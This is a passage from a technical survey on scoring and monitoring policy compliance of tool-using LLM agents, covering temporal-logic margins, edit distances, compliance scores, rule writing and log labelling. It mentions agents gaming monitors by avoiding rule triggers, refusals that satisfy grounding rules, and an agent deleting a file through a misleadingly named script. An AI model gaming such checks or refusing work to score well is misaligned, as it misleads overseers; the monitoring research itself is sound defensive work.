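The algorithm works from the innermost part of the formula outward and stores a value for each part at each event. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula and with the square of the number of events, which is fast enough for a run of a few hundred tool calls. Silvetti and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone that had to enter three areas in order, each within a time window. They took three flights with margins of 5, 3 and 1 seconds and made copies of each, adding random noise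 with a standard deviation of 2 seconds to the entry times. The copies still satisfied the rule 86%, 79% and 44% of the time, respectively.

Their other test simulated delivery robots in a hospital, where a robot had to load each item within 20 seconds of its creation. With no malicious robots, the median margin was −558 seconds for a fleet of ten, −21 for twenty and +20 for forty. The median item broke the rule in both smaller fleets, so a pass-or-fail verdict would not show how much better the fleet of twenty did. The two tests are decent evidence that the number behaves sensibly, though neither system resembles a language model calling tools.

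The definition applies to a finished record, which makes it hard to use during a run. After minute 20 of the refund run, no notification has arrived, so R3's margin is minus infinity until it jumps to 13 at minute 52. Silvetti and colleagues leave live monitoring to future work. For a plain deadline, the labelling function can instead compute how long the oldest unannounced refund has been waiting, and the rule can require this wait to stay at or below 60 minutes. The ordinary margin of that rule is also 13 minutes for the refund run, and it shrinks during the run as the wait grows. Time robustness is more useful for rules with several nested windows, where each part would otherwise need its own counter.

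### Edit distance to a rule

R4 lacks an event, so a natural measure is how much of the log would have to change. The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *Edit Distance for Pushdown Automata* (2015) defines the distance from a sequence to a set of sequences as the distance to the nearest member. The traces that satisfy a rule form such a set, so the distance from a broken run to the rule is the fewest edits that would repair the run.

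A program can find this number without listing every compliant trace. One can build a finite automaton from a formula of linear temporal logic on finite traces. The automaton moves between states as it reads events, and it accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) gives an example close to R4, in which a manual check during a negotiation may happen only after an automated one.

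For R4 and order B, the automaton needs two working states, "not looked up" and "looked up". Looking up B moves it from the first state to the second, and it permits a refund of B only in the second. All other events leave the state unchanged. To allow edits, the monitor can also change state as if an extra event had occurred, skip an event in the log, or treat an event as a different one. Each of these counts as one edit. After each event, the monitor records the fewest edits needed to reach each state.

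| Events read so far | Cheapest cost of "not looked up" | Cheapest cost of "looked up" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Look up A | 0 | 1 |
| Refund A | 0 | 1 |
| Refund B | 1 | 1 |
| Notify customer | 1 | 1 |

Being in "looked up" takes one edit from the start, because the monitor has to insert a lookup of B. Staying in "not looked up" takes no edits until the refund of B, when it takes one, because the monitor has to delete or replace the refund. The smallest total at the end is 1, so R4 was one edit away from being kept.

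*An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification* (Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) does this kind of calculation by finding a shortest path through an automaton with weighted transitions. For a trace that keeps the rule, the measure is the distance to the nearest trace that breaks it. For a trace that breaks the rule, it is minus the distance to the nearest trace that keeps it. The paper proves that the sign of any nonzero value correctly shows whether the trace keeps the rule. The value cannot be zero when distance is counted in whole edits, because a compliant trace and a violating one always differ by at least one edit.

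However, their version allows only substitutions, so traces of different lengths are infinitely far apart. They leave edit distance to future work. With substitutions alone, R4 would still have a distance of 1, but the repair would replace the refund of B with some harmless event, and the customer would not get the money. If the log contained only a refund of B, and the company required both the refund and a lookup before it, no one-event trace could satisfy the policy and the distance would be infinite. The distances in the table avoid this problem by allowing insertions.

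If every kind of edit is allowed, each needs a weight, which is the amount it adds to the distance. Inserting the lookup and deleting the refund both have a weight of 1 in the table, although the first corrects a failure to check the order and the second corrects a payment the agent should not have made. A company that wants the distance to count missing checks could set the weight of deleting or replacing a refund to 5. Inserting the lookup would then be the only repair with the lowest weight.

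Unlike the ordinary margin, this distance increases with repeated violations. An agent that refunds ten orders without looking any of them up is ten insertions from compliance, while an agent that skips one lookup is one insertion away. If the labelling function counts a single listing of all the customer's orders as a lookup of each, one insertion would repair all ten. That seems right, since the agent could have avoided all ten violations with one call.

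Edit distance is much less informative about runs that kept the rule. Every run that satisfies R4 is one edit from breaking it, because inserting a single refund of an unchecked order is enough. Allowing only deletions of lookups would instead count the recorded checks that separated the run from a violation, but this number would usually be 1 as well, because agents seldom need to look up the same order twice. The limitation matters little for latent failures, because they break the procedural rule and so have negative scores.

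Working with automata also avoids a problem with the ordinary margin, which tends to be too small when a rule splits one range into two. Jakšić and colleagues compared their tool with S-TaLiRo and Breach on a rule that keeps a reading between −30 and 30, and all three returned a margin of 30. They then split the range at 0 without changing what the rule permits. S-TaLiRo returned 0 and Breach a value just above 0, while their tool still returned 30. For a contradictory rule requiring a reading to be at least 5 and less than 5, their tool returned minus infinity, while the others returned ordinary-looking margins of −64 and −59. A check for contradictions would help anyone combining dozens of company policies.

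The drawback is that the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. R4 needs only a few states per order, so this matters more for rules with many conditions or long time windows. Jakšić and colleagues expect typical automata to be far smaller than the worst case, but they had not yet tested that.

Elkoussy and Perez use an edit distance on tool-calling agents as one term of a training reward, but they measure the distance to a single reference run. A call to the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5 to the distance, and a different tool, an insertion or a deletion adds 1. Suppose the reference run looks up A, looks up B, refunds both and notifies the customer. The refund agent's run is at distance 1 because it lacks a lookup. A run that looks up B before A is also at distance 1, because two of its calls have different arguments, although it obeys every rule.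 A distance to the rule gives this second run no penalty, so it is the better measure when there are several acceptable ways to do the job.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

Another approach, used in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025), gives every statement a degree of truth, extending fuzzy logic to sequences of events. The labelling function assigns each atomic proposition a number from 0 to 1 at each step. "Not φ" gets 1 minus the value of φ, and the other operators use the same minimums and maximums as a signed margin. The monitor stores the running minimums and maximums in registers, and its size grows only in proportion to the formula's.

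R1's normalized margin was 0.06 because the agent had 6% of its budget left. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.06 can mean something quite different, depending on how the labelling function scores the running total. The table compares two reasonable ways to score it.

| Score for the running total | At $470 | At $500 | At $940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the $500 budget left, cut off at 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − total/1000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

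With the upper choice, 0.06 means that R1 held with $30 to spare, while with the lower choice it means that the agent overspent by $440. The border between keeping and breaking a rule therefore depends on the labelling function, whereas a signed margin fixes it at zero.

Treating any positive value as success does not solve the problem. With the upper choice, the statement "the total exceeds $500 at some point" gets 0.94 for the refund run, although it is false. Negation on this scale reflects values around 0.5, so it moves a success threshold set anywhere else to the opposite side of 0.5.

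One possible fix is for the labelling function to give exactly 0.5 to every quantity at its limit, and for the monitor to subtract 0.5 from the final value. Negation then reverses the sign, and the subtraction doesn't affect minimums and maximums. The result is an ordinary signed margin from −0.5 to 0.5, with the same link between sign and verdict.

Adalat and Belardinelli wanted informative rewards for reinforcement learning, so they did not need a fixed border. They add one separately for safety rules. Once the agent breaks such a rule, the monitor returns a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, whatever the degree of truth would have been.

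The scale alone does not give events a distance from violation. A lookup that happened has value 1 and a missing lookup has value 0, so R4 is 0 for the refund run and 1 for a compliant one. Intermediate values must come from another source, such as a classifier that is 70% confident that a customer's message was a confirmation. A rule value of 0.7 would then reflect the classifier's confidence, and an agent with clear approval could score lower than one with ambiguous approval if the classifier misjudged the clear message.

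### Ranking violations without numbers

Robust LTL, which Tabuada and Neider introduced, needs no numerical inputs at all. It keeps the formulas of linear temporal logic but replaces true and false with five values. For the rule "always φ" on an endless run, the values from best to worst are:

1. φ always holds.
2. φ fails for a while, and from some point on it always holds.
3. φ keeps holding and keeps failing, forever.
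4. φ holds at some point, and from some later point on it never holds again.
5. φ never holds.

If a coding agent must keep a test suite passing, this separates one that broke the tests and repaired them from one that left them broken. Both count as violations under an ordinary verdict and under the ordinary margin of a pass-or-fail signal.

On runs that end, "eventually always" and "always eventually" both depend only on the last step, so robust LTL's second and third values merge into "φ failed at some point but holds at the end". R4 would get this merged value for the refund run, since its condition failed only at the refund of B. An agent that skipped nineteen lookups and then made one proper refund would get the same value, so robust LTL cannot count skipped checks.

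*ω-Regular Robustness* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) extends the idea to infinitely many values. In one of its comparisons, a condition fails once in every 2,000 steps on one endless run and once in every 3 steps on another. Robust LTL ranks the two runs equally, but the paper's method ranks the first higher. The method also ranks faster responses higher, even when a rule sets no deadline. If every request must eventually get a reply, a run that replies after two steps ranks above one that replies after ninety.

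Their method applies to runs that consist of some opening steps followed by a cycle that repeats forever. It builds an automaton from the rule and uses it to grade each step as helping, hurting or neutral. The value of a run has three parts, which it compares in this order:

- whether the run satisfies the rule (1 or −1);
- the average grade of the steps in the repeating cycle;
- how much better or worse the opening steps were than that average, added up over those steps.

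Since the verdict comes before everything else, the value is positive exactly when the rule holds. Fisman and Sudit also prove that negating the rule reverses the value, as it does with a signed margin. Unlike a signed margin, the value doesn't guarantee how many changes can be made to a run before its verdict changes, so it can show that one run was better than another, but not that a run was three steps from failure.

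Customer-service conversations don't repeat forever. One could pad a finished run with an endless series of "stopped" events, but the padding would become the repeating cycle, and everything the agent did would fall into the least important part of the value. The method better suits an agent that watches a queue indefinitely, although even then one can't tell from a log which cycle, if any, will continue. The automaton can also be exponentially larger than the smallest one for the rule. Fisman and Sudit offer definitions and proofs but no experiments on recorded systems, so it is hard to say how useful the rankings would be in practice.

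### Distance between embeddings

Some conditions have neither a number nor a reliable event in the log. For example, whether a customer has agreed to a refund depends on the meaning of a message. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in robotics, where the monitor has only camera images and a rule may require that a gripper has not picked up an object.

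An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. Whoever writes a rule supplies a few reference images of the condition, and the monitor measures the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding. The condition holds if this distance is at most a threshold ε, so its margin is ε minus the distance. The usual temporal arithmetic then applies to these margins.

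In their worked example, the rule is that the object is never in the robot's grip. The threshold is 0.409, and over four steps the distance to the reference images rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin, which is the threshold minus the distance, therefore falls from about 0.08 to 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02. The rule fails at the last step, when the robot grasps the object, and the shrinking margin would have given some warning.

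The threshold decides where the sign changes, so Kapoor and colleagues set it from labelled recordings in two ways. In the first, they pick the threshold with the best F1 score, a standard measure that balances false alarms against missed detections. In the second, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting how often the monitor misses the condition. For each calibration recording, they find the largest distance among the moments when the condition truly held. With 19 recordings and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest of these distances. A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of staying within the threshold whenever the condition holds.

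On a simple simulated car, the embedding conditions agreed with the true state at more than 96% of steps, with F1 scores from 0.80 to 0.85. For reaching a goal, the conformal threshold raised the share of true events detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. Results on simulated robot arms ranged from an F1 score of 0.96 on one task to 0.59 on sorting blocks.

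On five recordings of real robots, the monitor's average F1 score was 0.81, against 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that answered questions about the same frames. Five recordings and one weak competitor don't establish much about how embeddings compare with current models. The monitor got the order of events wrong in one of the five recordings, where different phases of the task had similar embeddings.

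A support desk could use the same method on text, with past messages in which customers clearly agreed to a refund as references. It would face a problem like that of similar-looking phases, because "yes, refund it" and "no, don't refund it" share most of their words and may well get similar embeddings. The margin's sign would still show which side of ε the distance fell on, but that may differ from whether the customer agreed. A margin of 0.01 is also in the units of one particular encoder, so replacing the encoder means calibrating again and makes new margins incomparable with those from older runs.

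### The compliance score

The compliance score combines verdicts instead of grading any single rule. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a positive weight and define the score of a trajectory as

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

With equal weights, this gives the refund run its score of 0.75, no matter how much of the budget was left. The run would also score 0.75 if the agent had looked up both orders but broken R1 by refunding $10,000 on orders that met the other rules. If the company gave R4 a weight of 5 and the other rules a weight of 1 each, the refund run would score 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

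AgentLTL divides its weight among six layers: choosing the right branch of a procedure, copying arguments from the user's request, the overall order of calls, the order within pairs of calls, the number of calls, and the exact value of every argument. The two order layers and the call-count layer together have about 73% of the weight. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight because one early arithmetic mistake can make many later checks fail, which would otherwise drag the score towards zero. None of the layers has rules about timing or resource use, so R1 and R3 would be additions.

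The score picks up departures from procedure that final answers don't show. On the paper's benchmark of synthetic arithmetic tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls, and its average score was 0.74. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures more closely, with an average score of 0.87, but only 43% of its answers were right. An agent that often gets the right answer without following the procedure is a good place to look for latent failures, although a wrong order of calls doesn't always mean that a needed check was missing.

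A score of 1 means that the agent broke no rule. A lower score means that it broke at least one, but you need the individual verdicts to tell which. An agent that refuses every refund also scores 1 on R1 to R4, so a perfect score doesn't show that the agent was useful. Elkoussy and Perez found a similar problem when they used questions about code repositories to test a rule that every name or number in an answer must appear in some tool's output. A stricter prompt made more answers satisfy the rule, but most of the additional ones were refusals, which contain no names to check.

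### Matching measures to rules

For the refund agent, a sensible report would list $30 for R1, 10 days for R2, 13 minutes for R3 and −1 edit for R4. Combining them into one minimum would require converting between minutes and missing lookups, which would be even harder to justify than converting between dollars and days. Separate numbers also make it easier to choose a remedy, such as faster notifications when the time margin is small or a check before payment when a lookup is missing.

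| Measure | What it measures | Does the sign give the verdict? | Agent rules it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time robustness | Total shift in event times that cannot change the verdict | Yes, except at zero | Deadlines and waiting periods, such as R3 |
| Edit distance to a rule | Fewest inserted, deleted or replaced events that would change the verdict | Yes | Required checks and approvals, such as R4, mainly once broken |
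| Truth values from 0 to 1 | Degree of truth under a chosen labelling | No sign; the verdict is recoverable if every limit sits at 0.5 | Quantities with a natural scale, such as the share of a budget |
| Robust LTL and ω-regular robustness | Rank by how persistently a rule holds or fails | No sign in robust LTL, though its top value means the rule held; yes in ω-regular robustness | Conditions that long-running agents should maintain or restore |
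| Embedding distance | Similarity to reference examples, relative to a threshold | Only as far as the encoder and threshold are right | Conditions that depend on meaning, such as consent in a message |
| Compliance score | Weighted share of rules kept | No sign; only a score of 1 shows that every rule held | Comparing agents on a long list of procedural rules |

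## Choosing what to monitor and writing the rules

Companies write their policies in prose, so someone has to turn each sentence into a formula before a monitor can calculate these measures. That person decides which calls count, over what period and in what unit, and any of these choices can turn a pass into a failure.

The following procedure is a proposal. It combines steps from published agent monitors with the extra choices that a margin requires.

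1. List the actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.
2. For each action, name the facts that make it permissible and find out where the company records them.
3. Decide whether each fact is an event or a number.
4. Set the scope, which may be a single call, a session, a customer or a day.
5. Set the time window, preferably in clock time.
6. Choose the unit, and a divisor if anyone will compare the margin with others.
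7. Run the monitor on trajectories that people have already judged.

Starting with irreversible actions keeps the list of actions to monitor short. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles airline and retail policies into checks on tool calls, does something similar by automatically removing read-only tools from every rule that requires a confirmation. But tool names alone can be misleading. In one of *VIGIL*'s test runs, the agent called a script named `secure_archive.py`, which made an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The log recorded the call to the script but not the deletion.

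### One policy sentence from start to finish

Suppose the refund agent's company adds this sentence to its policy: "Goodwill credits may not exceed $100 per customer in any 30 days." Issuing a credit is the irreversible action, since the customer can spend it at once.

The next step is to find the facts that the rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues sort agent policies by the information a monitor needs to check them. Some policies depend only on the current call, some on data from earlier in the run, and some on how long ago an event happened. Others depend on the meaning of free text, which their monitors cannot evaluate. The credit rule depends on the amounts and dates of past credits, including those from earlier conversations. These earlier credits aren't in the current trajectory, so the monitor has to read them from the company's accounts.

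Rules that depend on facts in a database are easy to leave out. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) wrote monitors for the 37 τ²-bench policy rules that they could decide from tool names, arguments and call order. They omitted the rules that needed facts from the database.

The total credit is a number, so the rule has a margin in dollars. Temporal logic has no operator for adding up payments, but the labelling function can keep a running total, much as Xiao and colleagues keep counters for cumulative quantities. Let credit30(*c*) be the credits that customer *c* has received today and in the previous 29 days. The rule is then G(credit30(*c*) ≤ 100) for every customer *c*. The natural divisor for the margin is the $100 limit.

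As a test case, suppose a customer received $40 on March 1, $35 on March 12 and $50 on April 2, each in a separate conversation. On March 12 the payment system rejected the agent's first request because the account number was wrong, and the agent sent it again. The highest 30-day total is $85, on April 2, so the correct margin is $15. Small changes to the rule give quite different results.

| What the rule adds up | Margin |
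|---|---|
| Completed credits per customer in any 30 days | $15 |
| The same, but including the rejected request | −$20 |
| Completed credits per conversation | $50 |
| Completed credits per customer in each calendar month | $25 |
| All completed credits the customer has ever received | −$25 |

Two of the wrong versions report a violation, so a test on runs with known verdicts would expose them. The conversation and calendar-month versions give the right verdict but the wrong margin, so someone also has to work out a few margins by hand. The test set should include violations that a wrong version would miss. For example, if a customer gets $60 on March 31 and $60 on April 1 in separate conversations, the correct margin is −$20, but the conversation and calendar-month versions both give $40.

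Known violations also show which rules are missing. Xiao and colleagues replayed their rules on recorded runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. For 19 of 23 models, the rules flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs, but overall they caught only about 75% of unsafe ones. Giving the monitor perfect information about its most influential event raised the share of unsafe runs caught by 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from missing rules, not from misread logs.

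### Five reusable patterns

Agent policies repeat a few forms, and *VIGIL* uses only six templates and a fallback. The table gives five patterns that suit tool-using agents. In the formulas, *x* is the order, file or permission that links two events, ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until".

| Pattern | Formula | Natural margin |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | G(spent ≤ B) | B minus the highest total, in dollars, calls or tokens |
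| Precedence | G(act(*x*) → O check(*x*)) | None while the rule holds, unless checks expire; the number of missing checks once it fails |
| Response within a deadline | G(request(*x*) → F≤d reply(*x*)) | Minutes to spare |
| No action after revocation | G(revoke(*x*) → (¬act(*x*) W grant(*x*))) | None while the rule holds; the number or value of forbidden actions once it fails |
| Grounding of claims | G(claim(*v*) → O output(*v*)) | None for names; the permitted error minus the actual error for numbers |

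Budgets are the easiest pattern to grade, and they can cover more than money. Xiao and colleagues also track consecutive calls to one tool, tokens used, and how many times agents have delegated a task to other agents. Sometimes the policy document sets no limit. In a study of published agent skills, *VIGIL* flagged an NVIDIA workflow with no cap on retries, where the agent kept resubmitting jobs to a GPU cluster. Whoever writes the rule then has to pick a number for B.

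A precedence rule has a margin if its check is valid only for a limited time. If an identity check is valid for 30 minutes and the agent changes the customer's address 22 minutes after the check, the margin is 8 minutes. The formula becomes G(act(*x*) → O≤30 check(*x*)).

The variable *x* does the same job as *o* in R4. *VIGIL* gives the example of an agent that processes dashcam video. The agent validated its final output but not the camera motion estimate that the output was based on. A precedence rule without *x* might accept one validation for both.

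When an agent obeys a rule against acting on revoked permission, there is no good margin for measuring how close it came to breaking the rule. Suppose a customer withdraws permission to charge a saved card. The time between the last charge and the withdrawal is a poor margin because a charge made one minute before the withdrawal was legitimate, and the customer chose when to withdraw. If the agent charges the card afterwards, the total charged is a reasonable measure of the violation's severity.

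Grounding rules require the agent's factual claims to appear in some tool's output. If a tool returned a delivery time of 5 days, the agent promised 4, and the rule allows an error of half a day, the margin is −0.5 days. The monitor should compare the promise only with the delivery-time field. If it searched the whole output for the nearest number, a 4 in a street address would make the false promise look exact.

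### Attempts and effects

The rejected credit request changed the margin in the test case because an attempt and its effect are different events. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) explains how confusing an attempt with its effect can cause errors. The paper also describes AgenticRV, a system for connecting different kinds of monitors to one agent.

If a monitor applies the rule "never make an unapproved request" to attempted requests, one unapproved attempt breaks the rule permanently, even if a guardrail blocks it. A guardrail that blocks calls whenever the monitor reports a violation will then block every later request, including approved ones. Resetting the monitor after each rejection isn't a general solution, because it can also erase approvals and revocations that later decisions depend on. Ferrando instead judges each request separately, given the effects the agent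 has already completed.

The same approach works for budgets. In the version of the refund run with a blocked request, the agent had paid $470 when it asked to pay another $90. The margin of that request is 500 − (470 + 90) = −$60, while the margin of the completed refunds is still $30. If the agent repeats the request twice, each repeat also has a margin of −$60. A running total of all requests would reach $740 and give a margin of −$240, although the agent was only trying to pay one $90 refund. Storing the two margins separately shows both how much the agent paid and what it tried to do.

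### What the monitor has to see

A monitor usually receives a filtered version of the log, and the filter may remove facts that the rule depends on. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when the remaining information is enough. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a history τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for that history. A monitor can always give the correct answer if and only if, for any two possible histories τ and τ′,

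obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

If two histories produce the same observations but require different answers, any monitor that relies only on those observations will be wrong about at least one of them.

Ferrando demonstrated this with a rule that an agent may send a report about an incident only after getting approval for that incident. He ran seven scripted sequences containing six unsafe report requests and two safe ones. With all the relevant information, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. When he removed the incident identifiers, the monitors could not distinguish a report on the approved incident from a report on a different one, and one unsafe report went out. A monitor that received only the reporting tool's events, without the approvals, blocked both safe reports. No language model chose the actions, so the counts illustrate the condition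 but don't measure how often real deployments violate it.

Computing a margin takes more information than computing a verdict because b(τ) is a number. A log that contains only "total within limit: yes" is enough to compute the verdict on R1, but not its $30 margin.

Filtering also changes any bound that a rule counts in steps. One of Ferrando's rules allows a repair only if the agent received approval within the previous six steps, so the margin is six minus the number of steps since approval. AgenticRV's temporal monitor counts one step when the agent requests a call and another when the call succeeds. Suppose the agent gets approval, runs two diagnostics, saves a checkpoint and then requests the repair.

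| What counts as a step | Age of approval | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Every request and every successful completion | 7 steps | −1 |
| One step per call | 4 steps | 2 |
| Every request and completion, with diagnostics filtered out | 3 steps | 3 |

Xiao and colleagues count one step per agent action, so a rule copied from Ferrando's system into theirs would become looser even if the rule's text and the agent's behavior stayed the same. A bound in minutes avoids this problem, as long as the log has reliable timestamps. If the company cares about the number of steps, the rule should state which events count as steps.

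### Model confidence as a signal

Rules can also use signals from the model's own text. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) apply signal temporal logic to a model's confidence as it reasons through a question. They divide the response into segments and average the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in each one. This gives a series such as 0.93, 0.88 and 0.71. For the rule "confidence never falls below 0.8", this series has a margin of −0.09.

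They used a program to find their rules instead of writing them by hand. It searched for formulas whose margins best separated correct answers from incorrect ones, then converted the margins into estimated probabilities that an answer was correct. They tested three models on four sets of multiple-choice or two-option questions. Formulas typical of wrong answers were similar across the question sets, while those typical of right answers varied more. The best thresholds differed considerably between questions, so they trained a second network to set them for each question.

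With Qwen3-8B on the CLadder benchmark, estimated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 20 for a simpler method based on average token scores. The formula-based method was much weaker at identifying individual errors. In a test that varied the number of formulas, the best version ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

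A rule writer could try a similar rule on a tool-using agent, such as requiring a confidence of at least 0.8 in the messages before a refund. But Mao and colleagues tested only reasoning questions, and their finding about thresholds makes a fixed 0.8 hard to justify. A low confidence margin might be a reason to review a run, but it wouldn't show that the agent came close to breaking a company policy.

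### Hand-written and machine-translated rules

Writing formulas by hand takes time and some training in logic, so several groups have asked language models to do it. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) compares the two approaches directly. Its rules have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a bank transfer triggers one rule, which prompts the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member.

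The hand-written rules in AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, caught 87% of risky code and 71% of the robots' hazardous actions. About 96% of the o1 rules' alarms on the robot tasks were correct, so most of the errors on those tasks were missed hazards.

Translation into signal temporal logic is harder because the numbers and time windows have to be right. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do it using tools for arithmetic, durations and unit conversion. They compared it with larger general-purpose models on the DeepSTL benchmark, which contains sentences generated from a grammar, and on their own STL-Bench, which uses engineering requirements that often involve calculations.

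| Test | ReasonSTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL, automatic matching | 81% (version without tools) | 66% | 57% |
| STL-Bench in English, automatic matching | 51% | 26% | 31% |
| STL-Bench in English, human judgment of 100 cases | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| STL-Bench in Chinese, automatic matching | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| STL-Bench in Chinese, human judgment of 100 cases | 51% | 49% | 51% |
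| About 200 hand-written requirements | 54% | 53% | 51% |

Automatic matching can count a harmless difference in a variable's name as an error, which helps explain why the general-purpose models scored much higher when people judged the translations. Some reference answers were also wrong. Even so, about half of the translations failed. Stronger models are now available, and customer-service policies may be easier to translate than engineering requirements, but these results don't support using translations without review. Ye and colleagues recommend their system only for drafting rules that experts then check.

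The mistakes can be small. In one of their examples, an antenna's pitch must stay under 1.2 degrees during a 120-second maneuver, and whenever it exceeds 0.8 it must fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The model placed the recovery requirement outside the "always", so that requirement applied only at the start. If the pitch starts at 0.3, rises to 1.0 and stays there, the correct rule has a margin of −0.2 degrees, while the model's translation has a margin of +0.2.

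Systems for agents reduce such errors by limiting what the model can write. Xiao and colleagues have a model fill in templates, then translate each formula back into English for a person to review. *VIGIL* accepts only clauses that match events and arguments in the recorded run and reports the rest as unsupported. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms. One false alarm occurred because the model dropped the word "bulk" from a policy restricting bulk calendar changes, so the monitor flagged an ordinary rescheduling.

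These results look much better than those for signal temporal logic, but they measure the accuracy of the verdicts on runs, not of the formulas. A rule with a limit of $480 instead of $500 would give the right verdict on most refund runs, yet every margin would be off by $20. Anyone using the margins should therefore check each number and unit against the policy, even if the verdicts look good.

Program checks can catch some scope errors before a person reads the rules. *NOMOS* dropped 11 candidate airline rules and 2 retail ones because they applied to every tool and it couldn't narrow them down. It also stops a tool from being its own precondition. Otherwise, a rule requiring a login before every call would prevent the agent from ever logging in. None of the candidates failed for naming only nonexistent tools.

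### Rules that are always true, too narrow or badly weighted

People trained in logic make mistakes too. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize English requirements. One requirement was that a vehicle's speed must go over 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. A participant wrote

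F≤30(speed > 100 → G≤20(speed > 100)).

This formula is true of every possible drive. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the condition before the arrow is false at that moment, so the whole "if" statement is true. If the speed stays above 100 throughout, the vehicle has met the requirement anyway. A margin makes the error look more convincing, because a car that drives steadily at 60 gets +40 under this formula, whereas the correct formula, F≤30 G≤20(speed > 100), gives −40.

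A sensible formula can also hold only because nothing triggered it, as R2 does when an agent issues no refunds. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) measures it in reinforcement learning. Dokhanchi and colleagues check for it in formulas alone and in recorded runs.

For an agent, the simplest check is to count the runs in which each rule's trigger occurred. If a refund rule never triggers in a thousand conversations, it may be that nobody asked for a refund, or that the rule was written with `issue_refund` when the tool is called `refund_order`. An agent trained on the margin could also learn to avoid the trigger.

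Rules can also contradict each other, so that no run satisfies them all. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* detects this by checking the rules against an empty trace before the agent starts, because in that system, if the empty trace fails, every other trace will fail too.

Scope errors are harder to detect because the formula often works on ordinary runs. Xiao and colleagues describe a rule that an agent must get confirmation before sending anything after it has read untrusted content. The formula they print is equivalent to ¬send W confirm, which has no term for reading. One confirmation at the start of the session would therefore permit sending after any amount of untrusted reading, and an agent that had read nothing untrusted would still need confirmation. The formula G(read → (¬send W confirm)) matches the description better, because after each reading it blocks sending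 until there is a new confirmation. A test run in which the agent gets confirmation, reads untrusted content and then sends a message would reveal the difference.

A score that combines rules can depend as much on their relative importance as on their wording. On τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues measured how often agents completed a task in all four attempts without breaking any rule. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three domains, although it reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks.

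Most of this gap came from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, its scores rose to 59%, 26% and 19%. In a compliance score with 37 equally weighted rules, breaking it would lower the score by less than 0.03, the same as changing a booking without permission. Neither scoring method reflects how much harm each violation does. A company that has no evidence for its weights can at least recalculate the scores with several sets of weights and see whether the ranking of its agents changes.

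## Turning agent logs into reliable monitor inputs

Even a correct formula gives a wrong margin if its inputs are wrong. R4 depends on whether the agent looked up order B, but a log contains only calls, results and messages. The labelling function therefore has to identify which entries count as a lookup of B. Alamdari and colleagues define this function as a mapping from the history so far to the set of propositions that are now true. It may need the whole history, because "yes, go ahead" is unclear without the question before it. For margins, it must also extract amounts, ages and times.

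### Four ways to label a log

| Method | Example from the refund run | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the tool call | Read the refund amount from the call's arguments | Misclassifying a tool by its name; counting a failed call as completed |
| Query system state | Get order B's age from the orders database | Missing or outdated records |
| Train a classifier | Estimate the probability that a message confirms a refund | Mistakes on unfamiliar wording; a badly placed threshold |
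| Ask a language model | Decide whether a message told the customer about both refunds | Misreading the text; overlooking a relevant passage |

Parsing logs takes very little time. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that reads existing logs in a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time for the run itself. But the monitor detects only failed tool executions, which poorly predicted wrong answers. In a live test, it withheld the answers to 186 tasks. An agent without the monitor got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the roughly 130 wrong answers that withholding 186 at random would have caught.

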